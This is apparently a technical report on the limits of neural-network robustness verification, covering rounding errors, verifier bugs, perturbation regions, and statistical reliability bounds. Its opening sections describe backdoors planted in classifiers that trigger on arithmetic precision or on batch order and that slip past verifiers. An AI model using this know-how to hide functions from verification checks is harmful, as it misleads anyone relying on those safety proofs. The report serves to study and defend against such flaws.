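A proof that accounts for rounding on one machine may still fail on another. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) demonstrated this in *No Soundness in the Real World* with networks that behave well in one computing environment and badly in another. They built a neuron that computes the three-term sum above, so its output differs between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and connected it to a backdoor (a hidden function) in a digit classifier. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

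Other versions used longer sums to detect the order of addition. One of them ran on a graphics processor with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. Its accuracy was 0.11% when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% when it classified them in batches of ten. The network, library and hardware were the same, but the batch size changed the order in which PyTorch added the numbers.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on these networks, with 100 test images each. No configuration reliably detected the backdoor that responds to precision. All ten failed on the hardest order-dependent network, although none of the eight environments tested triggered its backdoor. Six configurations gave false proofs for another order-dependent network, which failed in one of the eight environments. Jia and Rinard's earlier attack required the verifier and the product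 to use different precision, but the order-dependent backdoors work even when the precision is the same.

Both Murray's altered networks and these backdoors require somebody to tamper with the weights. There is less evidence of problems in networks without tampering. Manino and colleagues translated control networks from an earlier competition into C programs and rechecked 208 properties that verifiers had refuted. For two of these properties, none of the known counterexamples worked in the C version. At the usual radii, rounding alone is therefore probably a minor concern for a network that the developer trained and kept secure. Rounding is a more serious concern for a network from an outside supplier, because a backdoor can pass both accuracy tests and verification.

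### Verifying the program itself

One response is to verify the deployed code instead of a mathematical model of it. General software verifiers can analyse C programs, including their floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

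The tools gave the right answer in 11% of runs, a wrong one in 3%, and no conclusion in the rest. Of the 1,018 definite answers, 225 (22%) were wrong. Most of these were false alarms, in which a tool reported a violation that did not exist. For a safety case, the important errors are the 10 of 265 "safe" verdicts that were given to unsafe programs. All ten came from one tool, PeSCo, on networks that encode logic puzzles, much like the 3SAT networks in the proof that verification is NP-complete.

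Size is the greater obstacle. The tools did best on single layers and functions. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop but left unchanged for the comparison, was the most successful tool that gave no wrong answers. It solved 162 of the 912 programs, but none of the 331 based on networks from the neural-network competition. Those networks are far smaller than most image classifiers, with hidden layers of 32 to 256 neurons.

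These were the tools' 2024 versions. Known-answer tests have helped make such tools more reliable. ESBMC's wrong answers fell from 295 in its 2023 version to none in 2024, after an earlier edition of the benchmark revealed a mistake in one of its algorithms. The 2026 version also gave no wrong answers, but it solved only 114 programs.

### Rounding outward

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 then becomes the range from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218. Subtracting 16,777,216 leaves the range [0, 2], which contains both results the classifier could compute, 0 if it adds the 1 before subtracting and 1 if it adds it after.

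But if the verifier subtracts before adding 1, every step is exact and the range is [1, 1]. That range is correct for real numbers but misses the 0 that a product could compute. Outward rounding therefore covers the deployed network only if the verifier follows the product's order and precision. Szász and colleagues prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always give the lowest possible result. They note that the problem becomes much easier if the product always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order, but they do not offer a verifier that solves it.

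Verifiers that depend on ordinary optimisation solvers may lack even basic protection against rounding errors. Szász and colleagues retested a network that other researchers had designed in 2021 to exploit rounding inside such solvers. MIPVerify and two other verifiers wrongly verified it as robust.

### Allowing for every order of addition

Another approach is to calculate how large the rounding error could be for any order of addition. Each addition in 32-bit arithmetic has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴. For the three-term sum, this puts the computed result within about 4 of the true value of 1. The range from −3 to 5 is wide, but it contains the result of every order.

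Murray applies this kind of bound layer by layer to extend the Lipschitz certificate, which relies on a limit L on how fast the margin can change. The new condition for each rival class is

margin(x) > L × ε + E₁ + E₂

where the margin is the one that the network actually computes at x, rounding included. E₁ is the largest possible rounding error in that margin, and E₂ is the largest possible rounding error in the margin at any changed input in the region. The check has to allow for both because the limit L holds only for the real-number network. The argument therefore goes from the computed margin at x to the exact one, then to the exact margin at the changed input, and finally to the computed margin there.

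The extra terms reduce certified accuracy, shown here in percent:

| Test images | l2 radius | Assuming real numbers | Allowing for 32-bit rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

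For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and measured how far the 32-bit values differed from the 64-bit ones. These measurements replace part of the worst-case estimate, and the certificate remains sound.

The loss is under two points except on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST networks have the same design, so the network's size does not explain the difference. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, and CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to the radius. The method certified no images in 16-bit arithmetic, which matters because some hardware accelerators are optimised for 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

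Branch-and-bound verifiers could apply the same principle by proving that the margin stays above a threshold instead of zero. If rounding can change each score by at most 0.001 anywhere in the region, a proved margin of 0.002 or more is enough. The 0.001 limit must also be proved, because measurements on test images might miss the worst case.

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. It stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed small step, so sums come out the same in any order unless they exceed the largest number the format can store.

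### Checking the proof separately

These allowances for rounding don't protect against ordinary programming bugs. To guard against those, the verifier can write a log of its proof, which a much smaller program then checks.

For the small network with margin 2.5 − h1 − h2, the log would need three entries, one for each part of the square that branch and bound proved. Each entry would give the ReLU states that define the part and the straight line that replaces any undecided ReLU. The checker would confirm that the three parts cover the whole square and that the resulting bound is positive on each part. How the verifier chose its splits and slopes would not matter, so bugs in that complicated code could no longer produce a false proof.

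Such logs are not yet standard. Zhou and colleagues note that the first proof-producing method, from 2022, works only with one particular verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proof logs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Logs could also become very large, since a hard instance may have hundreds of thousands of parts. Anyone relying on a checked log must still trust the checker, the program that translated the model file into formulas, and the assumption of real-number arithmetic if the log uses it.

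### Verified certifiers and shared definitions

A developer can prove once that the certifying program is correct instead of checking each result. Tobler and colleagues did this, and their proof rules out the programming errors they had found in an earlier certifier. However, Murray's false certificates came from this verified program. The program behaved as proved, but the proof assumed that the network computes with real numbers. Even with a computer-checked proof, somebody still has to confirm that the theorem's assumptions hold for the product.

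The theory behind Murray's certifier covers floating-point arithmetic, and the proof assistant Rocq has checked nearly all of it. However, nobody has formally verified the certifier's code, about 2,000 lines of Python. Murray audited the code and confirmed that its real-number calculations match the results of Tobler and colleagues' verified program. The certifier also rejected every false certificate that the earlier searches had found. For now, users who want verified code have to accept a proof about an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers.

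Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, so a developer can define a network once, prove a theorem about that definition and run the same definition as a program. Because the proof and the program share one definition, a faulty translation between them cannot make them differ. The developer must still trust Lean's core checker and compiler, and the formal description of floating-point arithmetic must match the processor. If the product runs an exported copy in a faster library, the developer must also show that the copy computes the same thing.

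### Can an AI-written verifier be trusted?

Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, makes it more pressing to ask whether verification tools can be trusted. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they gave instructions in ordinary language and an AI system, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the program. It is a complex tool that combines several kinds of bounds with an optimisation solver and its own branch-and-bound program for graphics processors.

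Its record is better than that of most tools written in the usual way. It was credited with 1,947 proofs, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it, compared with one for α,β-CROWN. An older verifier from the same university group, nnenum, had 58. PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v also had none, but each solved fewer instances.

A clean record is still limited evidence. The competition established only that no other tool had refuted the 1,947 proofs. Even if someone had independently confirmed them all, standard statistics would show only that the error rate on similar problems is probably below 0.15%. Bugs also occur under specific conditions. The pooling bug in α,β-CROWN affected one type of layer under one condition, so thousands of correct results on other networks could not have revealed it.

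These limits apply equally to programs written by people. But an assessor might usually take some confidence from the developers' detailed understanding of their code, and that understanding may be weaker when an AI system wrote it. Independently checked proof logs and tests with planted counterexamples are the better basis for trust because they do not depend on who wrote the program.

Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the theory, its formal proofs and the certifier. Rocq checked the proofs regardless of how they were written, which left Murray to audit the definitions, assumptions and final theorems. The Python program had no comparable check, so confidence in it rests on testing and Murray's own review.

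### What a safety case should record

A robustness proof applies to one network in one computing environment, so a safety case should identify both precisely enough for others to reproduce the result.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | A digital fingerprint (hash) of the file that the verifier read and of the file in the product, with every conversion between them | Converting the weights to a shorter number format creates a different network |
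| Arithmetic | The number format, the rounding rule and the treatment of extremely small numbers | Murray's method works for 32-bit networks but certifies nothing at 16 bits |
| Runtime | The library and its version, the batch size, the number of threads and any speed optimisations | Changing the batch size from one to ten was enough to turn a backdoor off |
| Hardware | The processor or graphics processor, and its driver version | Different hardware may add numbers in a different order |
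| Verifier | The exact version and settings, and the versions of its libraries and solvers | Proofs for some pooling layers are unreliable if they predate the auto_LiRPA fix |

The record should also give the perturbation region as the verifier stored it. The common radius of 8/255 has no exact binary form. If the verifier rounds it down, the proof does not cover images at the very edge of the intended region.

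Some of these details will change during a product's life, for example when a supplier updates a driver. The developer should then run a stored set of test images in the new environment and compare the scores with the old ones. If any score differs by more than the proof's allowance for rounding, the proof does not apply to the new environment. Matching scores do not show that the proof still applies, because it has to cover every input in the region and the test covers only some of them.

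## Do the verified changes match those met in use?

A correct proof about the deployed network covers only the changes inside its perturbation region. Most proofs use an l∞ region with a radius of 8/255 or less. A camera on a car is exposed to fog, glare, dirt, new viewpoints and perhaps a sticker on a sign. Simple arithmetic on pixel values shows that these two sets of changes overlap very little. Researchers have therefore begun to verify regions built from rotations, camera movements and other changes that occur in use.

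### Why norm-bounded regions are so common

A norm-bounded region contains every input within a fixed distance of the original, measured by l∞, l2 or a similar norm. One number describes its size, so researchers can compare results without first agreeing on how to model a change such as fog. Norm-bounded regions also make verification calculations easier. An l∞ region gives each input value its own range, which is the starting point for interval bounds, and there is a simple formula for the minimum of a weighted sum over such a region. If the radius is small enough, every image in the region has the same true class as the original, so nobody has to label the new images.

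*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes how norm-bounded changes became the standard choice. Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, had meant them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions worked essentially by optimising for the chosen norm, and they did not seem to carry over.

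### What fits within eight brightness steps

If an image has a sharp vertical edge between a dark area of value 20 and a bright area of value 220, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes the values along the edge by 200 steps, which is 25 times the limit of 8/255. A shift by a fraction of a pixel mixes neighbouring values in proportion, so the largest shift within this limit is 8/200, or 0.04 pixels.

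Verified l2 regions are also too small to include the one-pixel shift. In a 32-by-32 colour image, shifting a top-to-bottom edge by one pixel changes 96 values and has an l2 length of about 7.7, while the largest radius in LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results is 0.42. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people hardly notice a one-pixel shift, but that for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms.

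The same arithmetic applies to other disturbances:

| Disturbance | Example | Change, in brightness steps | Largest amount inside 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | One pixel across the edge | 200 | 0.04 pixels |
| Brighter light | The same amount added to every value | Equal to that amount | 8 steps, or 3% of the range |
| Fog | A dark value of 20 fades to a grey of 200 | 180 | 4% of the full effect |
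| Glare | A value of 100 rises to 255 | 155 | 5% of the full effect |
| Blur | Each value becomes the average of itself and its two neighbours | 67 at the edge | 12% of the full effect |
| Dirt or a sticker | A dark spot of 20 covers a value of 220 | 200 | A spot that is 96% transparent |

Even mild camera noise can move an image outside the verified region. Suppose each colour value receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of two steps on the 0–255 scale. After rounding, about 6% of 32-by-32 images and 96% of 224-by-224 images will have at least one value that is more than 8 steps off. The noise is probably harmless, but a proof for changes of up to 8/255 does not cover those images.

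Most images in the region never occur in use. It contains up to 17 to the power 3,072 images, of which uniform brightening and darkening account for 17, counting the original. In nearly all the others, each value changes independently of its neighbours. The verifier must also prove that the classification holds when thousands of values shift in exactly the directions that push this particular network towards an error, which weather is unlikely to cause. Whether a proof at 8/255 succeeds or fails, it therefore does not show how the classifier will perform in fog.

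### Attackers who ignore the limit

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would have to keep every change imperceptible, and found no compelling example. This weakens the case for small regions as protection against deliberate attack. Somebody who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate it. A spammer designs an image from scratch, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything.

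A well-known example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to miss it can cover it with a bag, stick a picture of another sign over it or knock it down. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning, and wind also knocks signs down, so the car has to handle missing signs anyway.

They also tested a digit classifier that had been adversarially trained and had resisted every published attack within l∞ distance 0.3. Their attack was not bound by that limit, but it changed only background pixels more than two pixels away from any stroke, so the digit stayed readable. It succeeded on every image. A simpler attack, which drew a random line across the digit, typically needed six attempts to succeed.

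An attacker may be able to succeed without changing any input, by submitting ordinary ones until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It would take few attempts against Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network for radius 8/255, which misclassifies 43% of unaltered photographs.

A proof answers part of this objection. Gilmer and colleagues also complain that later attacks kept breaking published defences, including 18 in three papers alone. A worst-case bound avoids that cycle because it holds against any attack within its region. But the choice of region assumes that the attacker will stay inside it, and someone can leave it by, for example, sticking tape on an object.

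Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much weight ordinary accuracy deserves, and argued in the same paper that it depends on how often attackers are present. Kaulen's networks can be compared with a hypothetical ordinary network that classifies 95% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones. If all errors count equally, the network certified at 8/255 makes fewer errors than the ordinary one only if more than about half of all inputs come from an attacker who stays within that radius. For the standard network certified at 2/255, the threshold is about 15%. Few systems face attacks that often, although a single attacked input may do far more harm than an ordinary error.

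### Regions in which the true class changes

Enlarging the region to include fog would not solve the problem. Dense fog can change a pixel value by 180 steps, and an l∞ region of that size around an image of a stop sign also contains images of other signs. A classifier that gave one answer throughout the region would misclassify them.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with the digit classifier certified at l∞ distance 0.4. They took 100 test digits and searched the training images of other classes for the closest match to each, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then made each test digit as similar to its match as the distance limit allowed. Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The automated attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit, which happened for 37 of the 100 images at distance 0.4 and for 21 at 0.3.

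The certified classifier kept the original label on 96 of the 100 images at distance 0.4, including at least 33 of the 37 that people read as a different digit.

Training for robustness made this error more common. Among the images to which people gave a new label after a change of distance 0.3, an ordinary network also gave the new label for 33%, while a network adversarially trained for that distance did so for none. The samples are small, but across a series of networks, agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data raised agreement, but not to the level of an ordinary network.

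Shifting an image of a digit by one pixel can change a pixel's value by 0.78 on the 0-to-1 scale without changing the digit, while a carefully chosen change of 0.4 turns it into another digit. Any l∞ radius large enough to include the shift therefore also includes the 0.4 change. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

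In other studies, people's reading of photographs changed at radii larger than the usual 8 steps. A change of 16 steps can make a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, and changes of 25 steps reliably misled people who labelled CIFAR-10 images. However, 8 steps can be enough to remove a faint object. If a distant sign differs from the sky behind it by 8 steps or less, the region contains a picture with no sign in it.

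### Violations that a person would accept

An ambiguous original image causes the reverse problem, in which the verifier reports a violation that a person would not count as one. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows a handwritten 0 that also resembles a 6. The verifier α,β-CROWN found a slightly changed version that the network classifies as a 6, which is a reasonable answer.

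To count such cases, they ran the verifier on six networks from earlier competitions, using about 1,000 images from each dataset. The l∞ radius was 0.03 or 0.05 for digits and 0.03 for CIFAR-10 photographs. In place of the human expert, they used a panel of other neural networks, nine for digits and thirteen for photographs. If about 30% of the panel gave the changed image the same label as the tested network, they counted the violation as a false positive.

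| Images | Violations found | False positives, by panel | Share | Share after manual check of one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 3,320 | 190 | 5.7% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2,231 | 75 | 3.4% | 5.7% |

These shares come from the paper's counts. The paper's text gives 6.9% and 1.95% for the panel, but these figures match only the first network in each group. It also gives 12.86% for the manual check of digits, which does not match the counts.

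Afzal and colleagues then relaxed the property to accept any label the panel considered reasonable for the original image. On the digit network they checked by hand, false positives fell to 3.2% of the violations. The number of images proved robust rose only from 294 to 307, out of nearly 1,000. At these radii, the great majority of reported violations are therefore real errors, and a more lenient property would not make this network look much safer.

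### Starting from the conditions of use

A developer could instead begin by listing what can degrade the camera's images. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this. Its example lists 22 causes, including a misaligned lens, scratches, contaminants, low light and distortion by the windshield. Experts decide whether each cause alters the brightness of pixels, their position or both, and assign it a few levels, such as "normal", "low" and "high". The six causes that arise from everyday use of the vehicle yield 108 feasible combinations of levels. Each combination becomes part of a requirement, for example that the system must detect pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres away under those conditions.

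This method describes real conditions, such as "lens scratch: high", but no verifier can process them until somebody turns each one into a formula. A norm has the opposite weakness, because an l∞ region is mathematically exact but gives little information about conditions on the road.

For some conditions this is fairly easy. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, replace the distance in the robustness claim with a transformation T, which has a few adjustable settings d:

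for every d in D: argmaxᵢ fᵢ(T_d(x)) = y

For a change of lighting, T multiplies every pixel value by a contrast factor and adds a brightness offset, so d is these two numbers. For a shift, d is the number of pixels the image moves in each direction. D is the range of values of d that the developer wants to cover. The proof assumes that T describes the disturbance correctly and that d stays within D, but it no longer assumes that the change is small in every pixel.

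Kouvaros and Lomuscio add the transformation T to the front of the network as extra layers and encode everything as a mixed-integer linear program. They tested a small digit classifier, which had an accuracy of 93%, on 100 images it classified correctly, with a limit of 200 seconds per image. For shifts of up to three pixels, their tool settled 63 images and found none of them robust. For the narrowest range of lighting changes, it settled all 100 and found two robust. Some of these failures may arise because the method can also let each pixel vary within an l∞ region, to allow for shifts by fractions of a pixel. But digit classifiers of this kind can be very fragile. Another one they trained on ordinary digits classified only 19% of transformed digits correctly, and retraining with over 10,000 transformed images raised this to just 26%.

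### Rotation, blur and stickers

Rotation is harder because it moves pixels to positions between the points of the grid. Rotating a 32-by-32 image by one degree moves its corners by about 0.4 pixels, so the software computes each new pixel value from the neighbouring old ones. Each value changes along its own curve as the angle changes.

The verifier could record the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the range of angles. This produces a box, much like an l∞ region but with a different width for each pixel. The box allows every pixel to take its worst value at once, although no single angle does that. A tighter method bounds each pixel's value between two linear functions of the angle, which keeps track of which values rise and fall together. Linear relaxation improves on interval bounds in the same way. *GSmooth* (2022) describes the main deterministic approaches: DeepG uses linear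 relaxations, VeriVis checks every outcome when the transformation's parameters have finitely many values, and Semanify-NN adds a layer in front of the network that converts the problem to ordinary verification under a norm bound.

When the inputs are only one or two settings, a verifier can also split their ranges into many small pieces, which is impractical for thousands of separate pixel values.

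Randomized smoothing also works for transformations. The program randomly varies the transformation's settings, such as the amount of blur, instead of adding noise to the pixels, and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. *TSS* (2020) used this approach to provide the first useful certificates on ImageNet for some transformations, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered images. *GSmooth* performs about as well on Gaussian blur and shifts and extends the method to more complex transformations. The guarantee still holds only with a set confidence and only for the classifier that uses the vote.

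Verifying robustness to a sticker requires a different kind of region, in which a few pixels may change completely and the rest not at all. One method classifies many narrow strips of the image separately and counts the votes. If there are 224 strips, one starting at each column of the image and each 19 pixels wide, a sticker 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. Each touched strip can move one vote from the right class to a wrong one, which cuts the lead by at most two. The right class therefore still wins if it leads by more than 100 votes, whatever the sticker looks like. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) made this approach practical. Its networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on unaltered images and took only two to five times as long to run as a standard image classifier.

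This certificate comes closest to the attack on a stop sign. It assumes a single sticker of limited size and no change elsewhere in the picture, so it does not apply to a sticker seen in fog or one that covers the whole sign.

### Camera motion

When a camera moves, nearby objects shift more than distant ones, and parts of the scene disappear behind others. A formula that acts on the original image alone cannot reproduce this, because the image does not record how far away things are.

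The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues included in VNN-COMP 2026, supplies the missing information with a detailed three-dimensional map of indoor scenes. Projecting the map onto images from slightly different camera positions gives the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier has to prove that a small network, which chooses among 20 labels, gives the same label to every image between those limits.

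The movements are minute. Typical radii are a hundredth of a millimetre for a change of position and 0.00025 degrees for a rotation. The images are 56 pixels wide, so if they span about 60 degrees, that rotation moves the picture by roughly a four-thousandth of a pixel. Recent robotics research uses far larger movements:

| Work | Camera rotation | Camera shift | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
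| MetaRoom | 0.00025 degrees | 0.01 mm | Proof |
| *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) | Up to 1 degree | Up to 1 mm | Statistical guarantee from random samples |
| *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) | 2 to 25 degrees | 5 to 50 degrees around the workspace | Tests |

The last two concern robot controllers, not classifiers, but they give an idea of scale. *LIBERO-RIG* simulates badly mounted cameras. The smallest twist of its fixed scene camera, shown in the table, is 8,000 times the rotation in MetaRoom.

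A MetaRoom proof assumes that the map is accurate, nothing in the room moves and the light stays the same. It also assumes that the recorded limits include every image the camera could produce during the movement. These limits form a box, so the verifier again ignores how pixels change together, which may partly explain the tiny radii.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) does not need a complete three-dimensional map because its proof assumes a flat scene. A homography is the formula that relates two views of a flat surface, such as a runway or a road sign. It gives each pixel value as a function of the camera's position and angle. A limit on how fast that value can change yields straight-line bounds, which a verifier can use in the same way as those for rotation. The method revealed weaknesses to camera motion in a runway classifier, and the paper still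 describes verification against such motion as an open problem.

### Learned changes and paraphrases

No simple formula describes snow on a lens or wear on a road sign, but a neural network can learn to imitate such changes from examples. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests this idea on handwritten digits. A generator network takes a clean digit and a short list of numbers describing a change, and produces the changed digit. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one large network and tries to prove that the classifier's answer is correct for every list of numbers within a small distance of a typical one.

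The norm still applies, but it now limits the generator's input instead of the pixels. The proof assumes that the generator can produce every change that matters. If the generator has never learned to produce heavy snow, the proof does not cover heavy snow, and the verifier's output would not reveal the omission. The benchmark uses shear, which slants the digit and has an exact formula. It therefore shows that verifiers can handle such a combined network, but not that generators accurately reproduce changes that have no formula.

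Text poses a similar problem because there is no natural way to change a sentence by 3%. The safeNLP benchmark in the same competition covers two tasks, recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and recognising certain medical queries. Each sentence has variants with the same meaning, made by altering characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Another model turned every variant into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers that represents its meaning. The region is the smallest box that contains all the variants' embeddings, and the verifier checks whether a small classifier gives the same answer throughout the box.

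This proof covers the small classifier but not the much larger model that produces the embeddings. It applies to new paraphrases only if they fall inside the box, which is far from certain. Suppose the developers generate 100 variants and the 30 numbers vary independently. For each number, a new variant has a 2 in 101 chance of falling outside the range seen so far, so it has about a 45% chance of falling outside the box. With 1,000 variants, that chance is about 6%. These figures would be lower if the numbers are related, and higher if users phrase things in ways that the language model never would.

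The box may also contain sentences with a different meaning, for which the classifier should change its answer. Enlarging the box to include more paraphrases makes this problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar problem with digits.

### Common corruptions

Corruptions are unintended changes to an image, such as blur, rain, snow and transmission errors. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers usually assess robustness to corruptions with benchmark tests, which run the network on a fixed collection of corrupted images, and reserve verification for deliberate attacks. A benchmark test measures average performance on those images and doesn't guarantee performance on others, but it can include conditions that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

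Certified networks might do well on such tests even though their certificates do not cover the changes. Gilmer et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under attack and errors under random noise have a common cause. The geometry behind randomized smoothing illustrates this. Suppose the boundary with another class is flat, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ makes the network misclassify 1% of noisy copies of an image. The boundary is then 2.3σ from the image. For an image with 3,072 values, the noise typically has a length of 55σ, so an attacker can cause an error with a change only about 1/24 as long. Training that moves the boundary further from the image should reduce both kinds of error.

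That argument is strongest for noise that affects each pixel independently. Fog and blur change neighbouring pixels together, so a network may resist noise but not fog or blur. *TSS* provides some evidence that training for the relevant change matters. In almost all settings, its networks were much more robust than ordinary networks to attacks based on the transformations it certifies.

Researchers have not settled whether today's certified networks resist common corruptions better than ordinary ones. They normally publish accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy, neither of which measures resistance to these corruptions. Certified networks also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Kaulen's standard network for 8/255 classifies 57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. An ordinary network with 95% accuracy would have to lose 38 percentage points in fog to fall to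 that level, even if the certified network lost nothing. A developer who expects certified training to help in bad weather should therefore run both networks on the same corrupted images and compare how many each classifies correctly.

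## What do verified test points say about inputs not yet seen?

A developer who has proved a classifier robust at 10,000 test images knows how it will classify any input in a small region around each one. Nearly every image a camera takes in use will fall outside these regions. Any claim about those images needs a further argument, and most available arguments are statistical.

### How much the proofs cover

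An l∞ region of radius 8/255 allows at most 17 of the 256 brightness levels for each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour image. The region therefore contains at most (17/256) to the power 3,072 of all possible images, or about 10 to the power −3,618. Together, 10,000 such regions contain at most about 10 to the power −3,614 of all possible images.

The share of real inputs that fall inside a verified region matters more than the share of all possible images, because almost all possible images are meaningless noise that no camera will ever produce. For photographs, both shares are close to zero. Even mild camera noise usually takes a full-size photograph outside such a region, so the proof for one picture of a parked car would probably not cover a second picture of the same car.

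According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), designers would ideally like to know about all "relevant" regions. That set has no formal definition, so developers verify the regions around test images instead.

A guarantee can cover more new images if it measures closeness by features, the values in one of the network's inner layers, instead of by pixels. *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) applies this approach to a network that estimates where the centre of a lane is. If training fully succeeds, the network's estimate for a new image is guaranteed to be close to a training image's label whenever the new image's features all lie within a set distance of that training image's features. Two photographs can differ in thousands of pixels and still have similar features, so this condition is easier to meet than closeness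 in pixels. However, the theorem does not show that any particular new image will meet the condition, or that the training image's label is right for the new image. If the network has never learned to detect temporary lane markings, a road with them and a road without them may have nearly the same features but different correct answers.

### The 3/n bound

The developer can instead treat the test images as a sample. Suppose an input passes if the network classifies it correctly and a verifier proves that answer for the whole region around it. Let p be the share of inputs in use that would not pass. The chance that n independent inputs all pass is then (1 − p)^n, the same model that Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply to ordinary programs. Setting this chance to 5% gives

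(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If p were any larger, a run of n passes would have a chance of less than 5%, so 3/n is an upper bound on p with 95% confidence. With 10,000 passes and no failures, the bound is 0.0003. A bound of 10⁻⁹ per input requires three billion passes.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and today's image classifiers fail on far more than one test image. Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network passed on 6,604 of 10,000 test images at radius 2/255. This gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 35%, so the developer can expect at least 65% of new images of the same kind to pass.

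Proofs support a claim about changes to new inputs, but they do not improve the bound on ordinary errors. If a network classifies 10,000 sampled images correctly, the same formula bounds its error rate at 0.0003 even without verification. If all 10,000 images also have proofs, the developer can claim that, for at least 99.97% of new inputs, no change within the region would cause a wrong answer.

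### What the bound assumes

The bound requires independent draws. Suppose 10,000 video frames come from 100 clips, and the frames in each clip pass or fail together. The sample then contains only 100 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 3%. An attacker who searches for inputs that fail breaks this assumption completely.

The operational profile must also stay the same. A sample from summer roads does not support a bound for winter roads, a new camera, or a country with different signs.

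Finally, the labels must be correct. If the labeller and the network misread a dirty sign the same way, the error counts as a pass. A bound of 0.0003 therefore needs labels with an error rate below 0.0003, which is hard to achieve for some tasks. In Cheng's preliminary trials, people who quickly marked the centre of a lane twice on the same 1,280-pixel-wide image commonly placed the two marks 10 pixels apart.

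Bayesian methods can combine the sample with other evidence, but they still rely on these assumptions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats each run of a classifier as an independent draw from a stable profile. The assessor uses earlier evidence to form beliefs about the rates of false alarms and missed detections, then updates them with the observed results. Because such beliefs are usually too vague to determine a single starting distribution, the assessor considers every distribution that fits them and reports the one that supports the claim least.

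### The reliability assessment model

Zhao and colleagues proposed a model that combines robustness evidence with the operational profile. Dong and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, extended it and built safety-argument templates on it. The model divides the input space into m small cells. For cell i, Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in the cell, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier gets such an input wrong. The overall probability of a wrong answer is then

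λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m

This is the integral for λ from the start of the report, split into pieces. The teams' main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The points might stand for red and green traffic lights. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the square into cells so small that each should contain only one true class. From the distances between points of different classes, the researchers estimated that a size below 0.004013 was safe. They chose 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
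2. Estimate each Opᵢ by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over every collected point and adds up the bumps. The height of the total at the cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, gives Opᵢ.
3. Estimate each λᵢ. If the cell contains labelled points, their label is taken as the true class. If it is empty, the network classifies random points from the cell, and its most common answer serves as the true class. The network then classifies random points, and λᵢ is the share it gets wrong. If a cell contains points from different classes, λᵢ is simply set to 1.
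4. Multiply, add up, and combine the uncertainties of all the estimates into an upper bound on λ.

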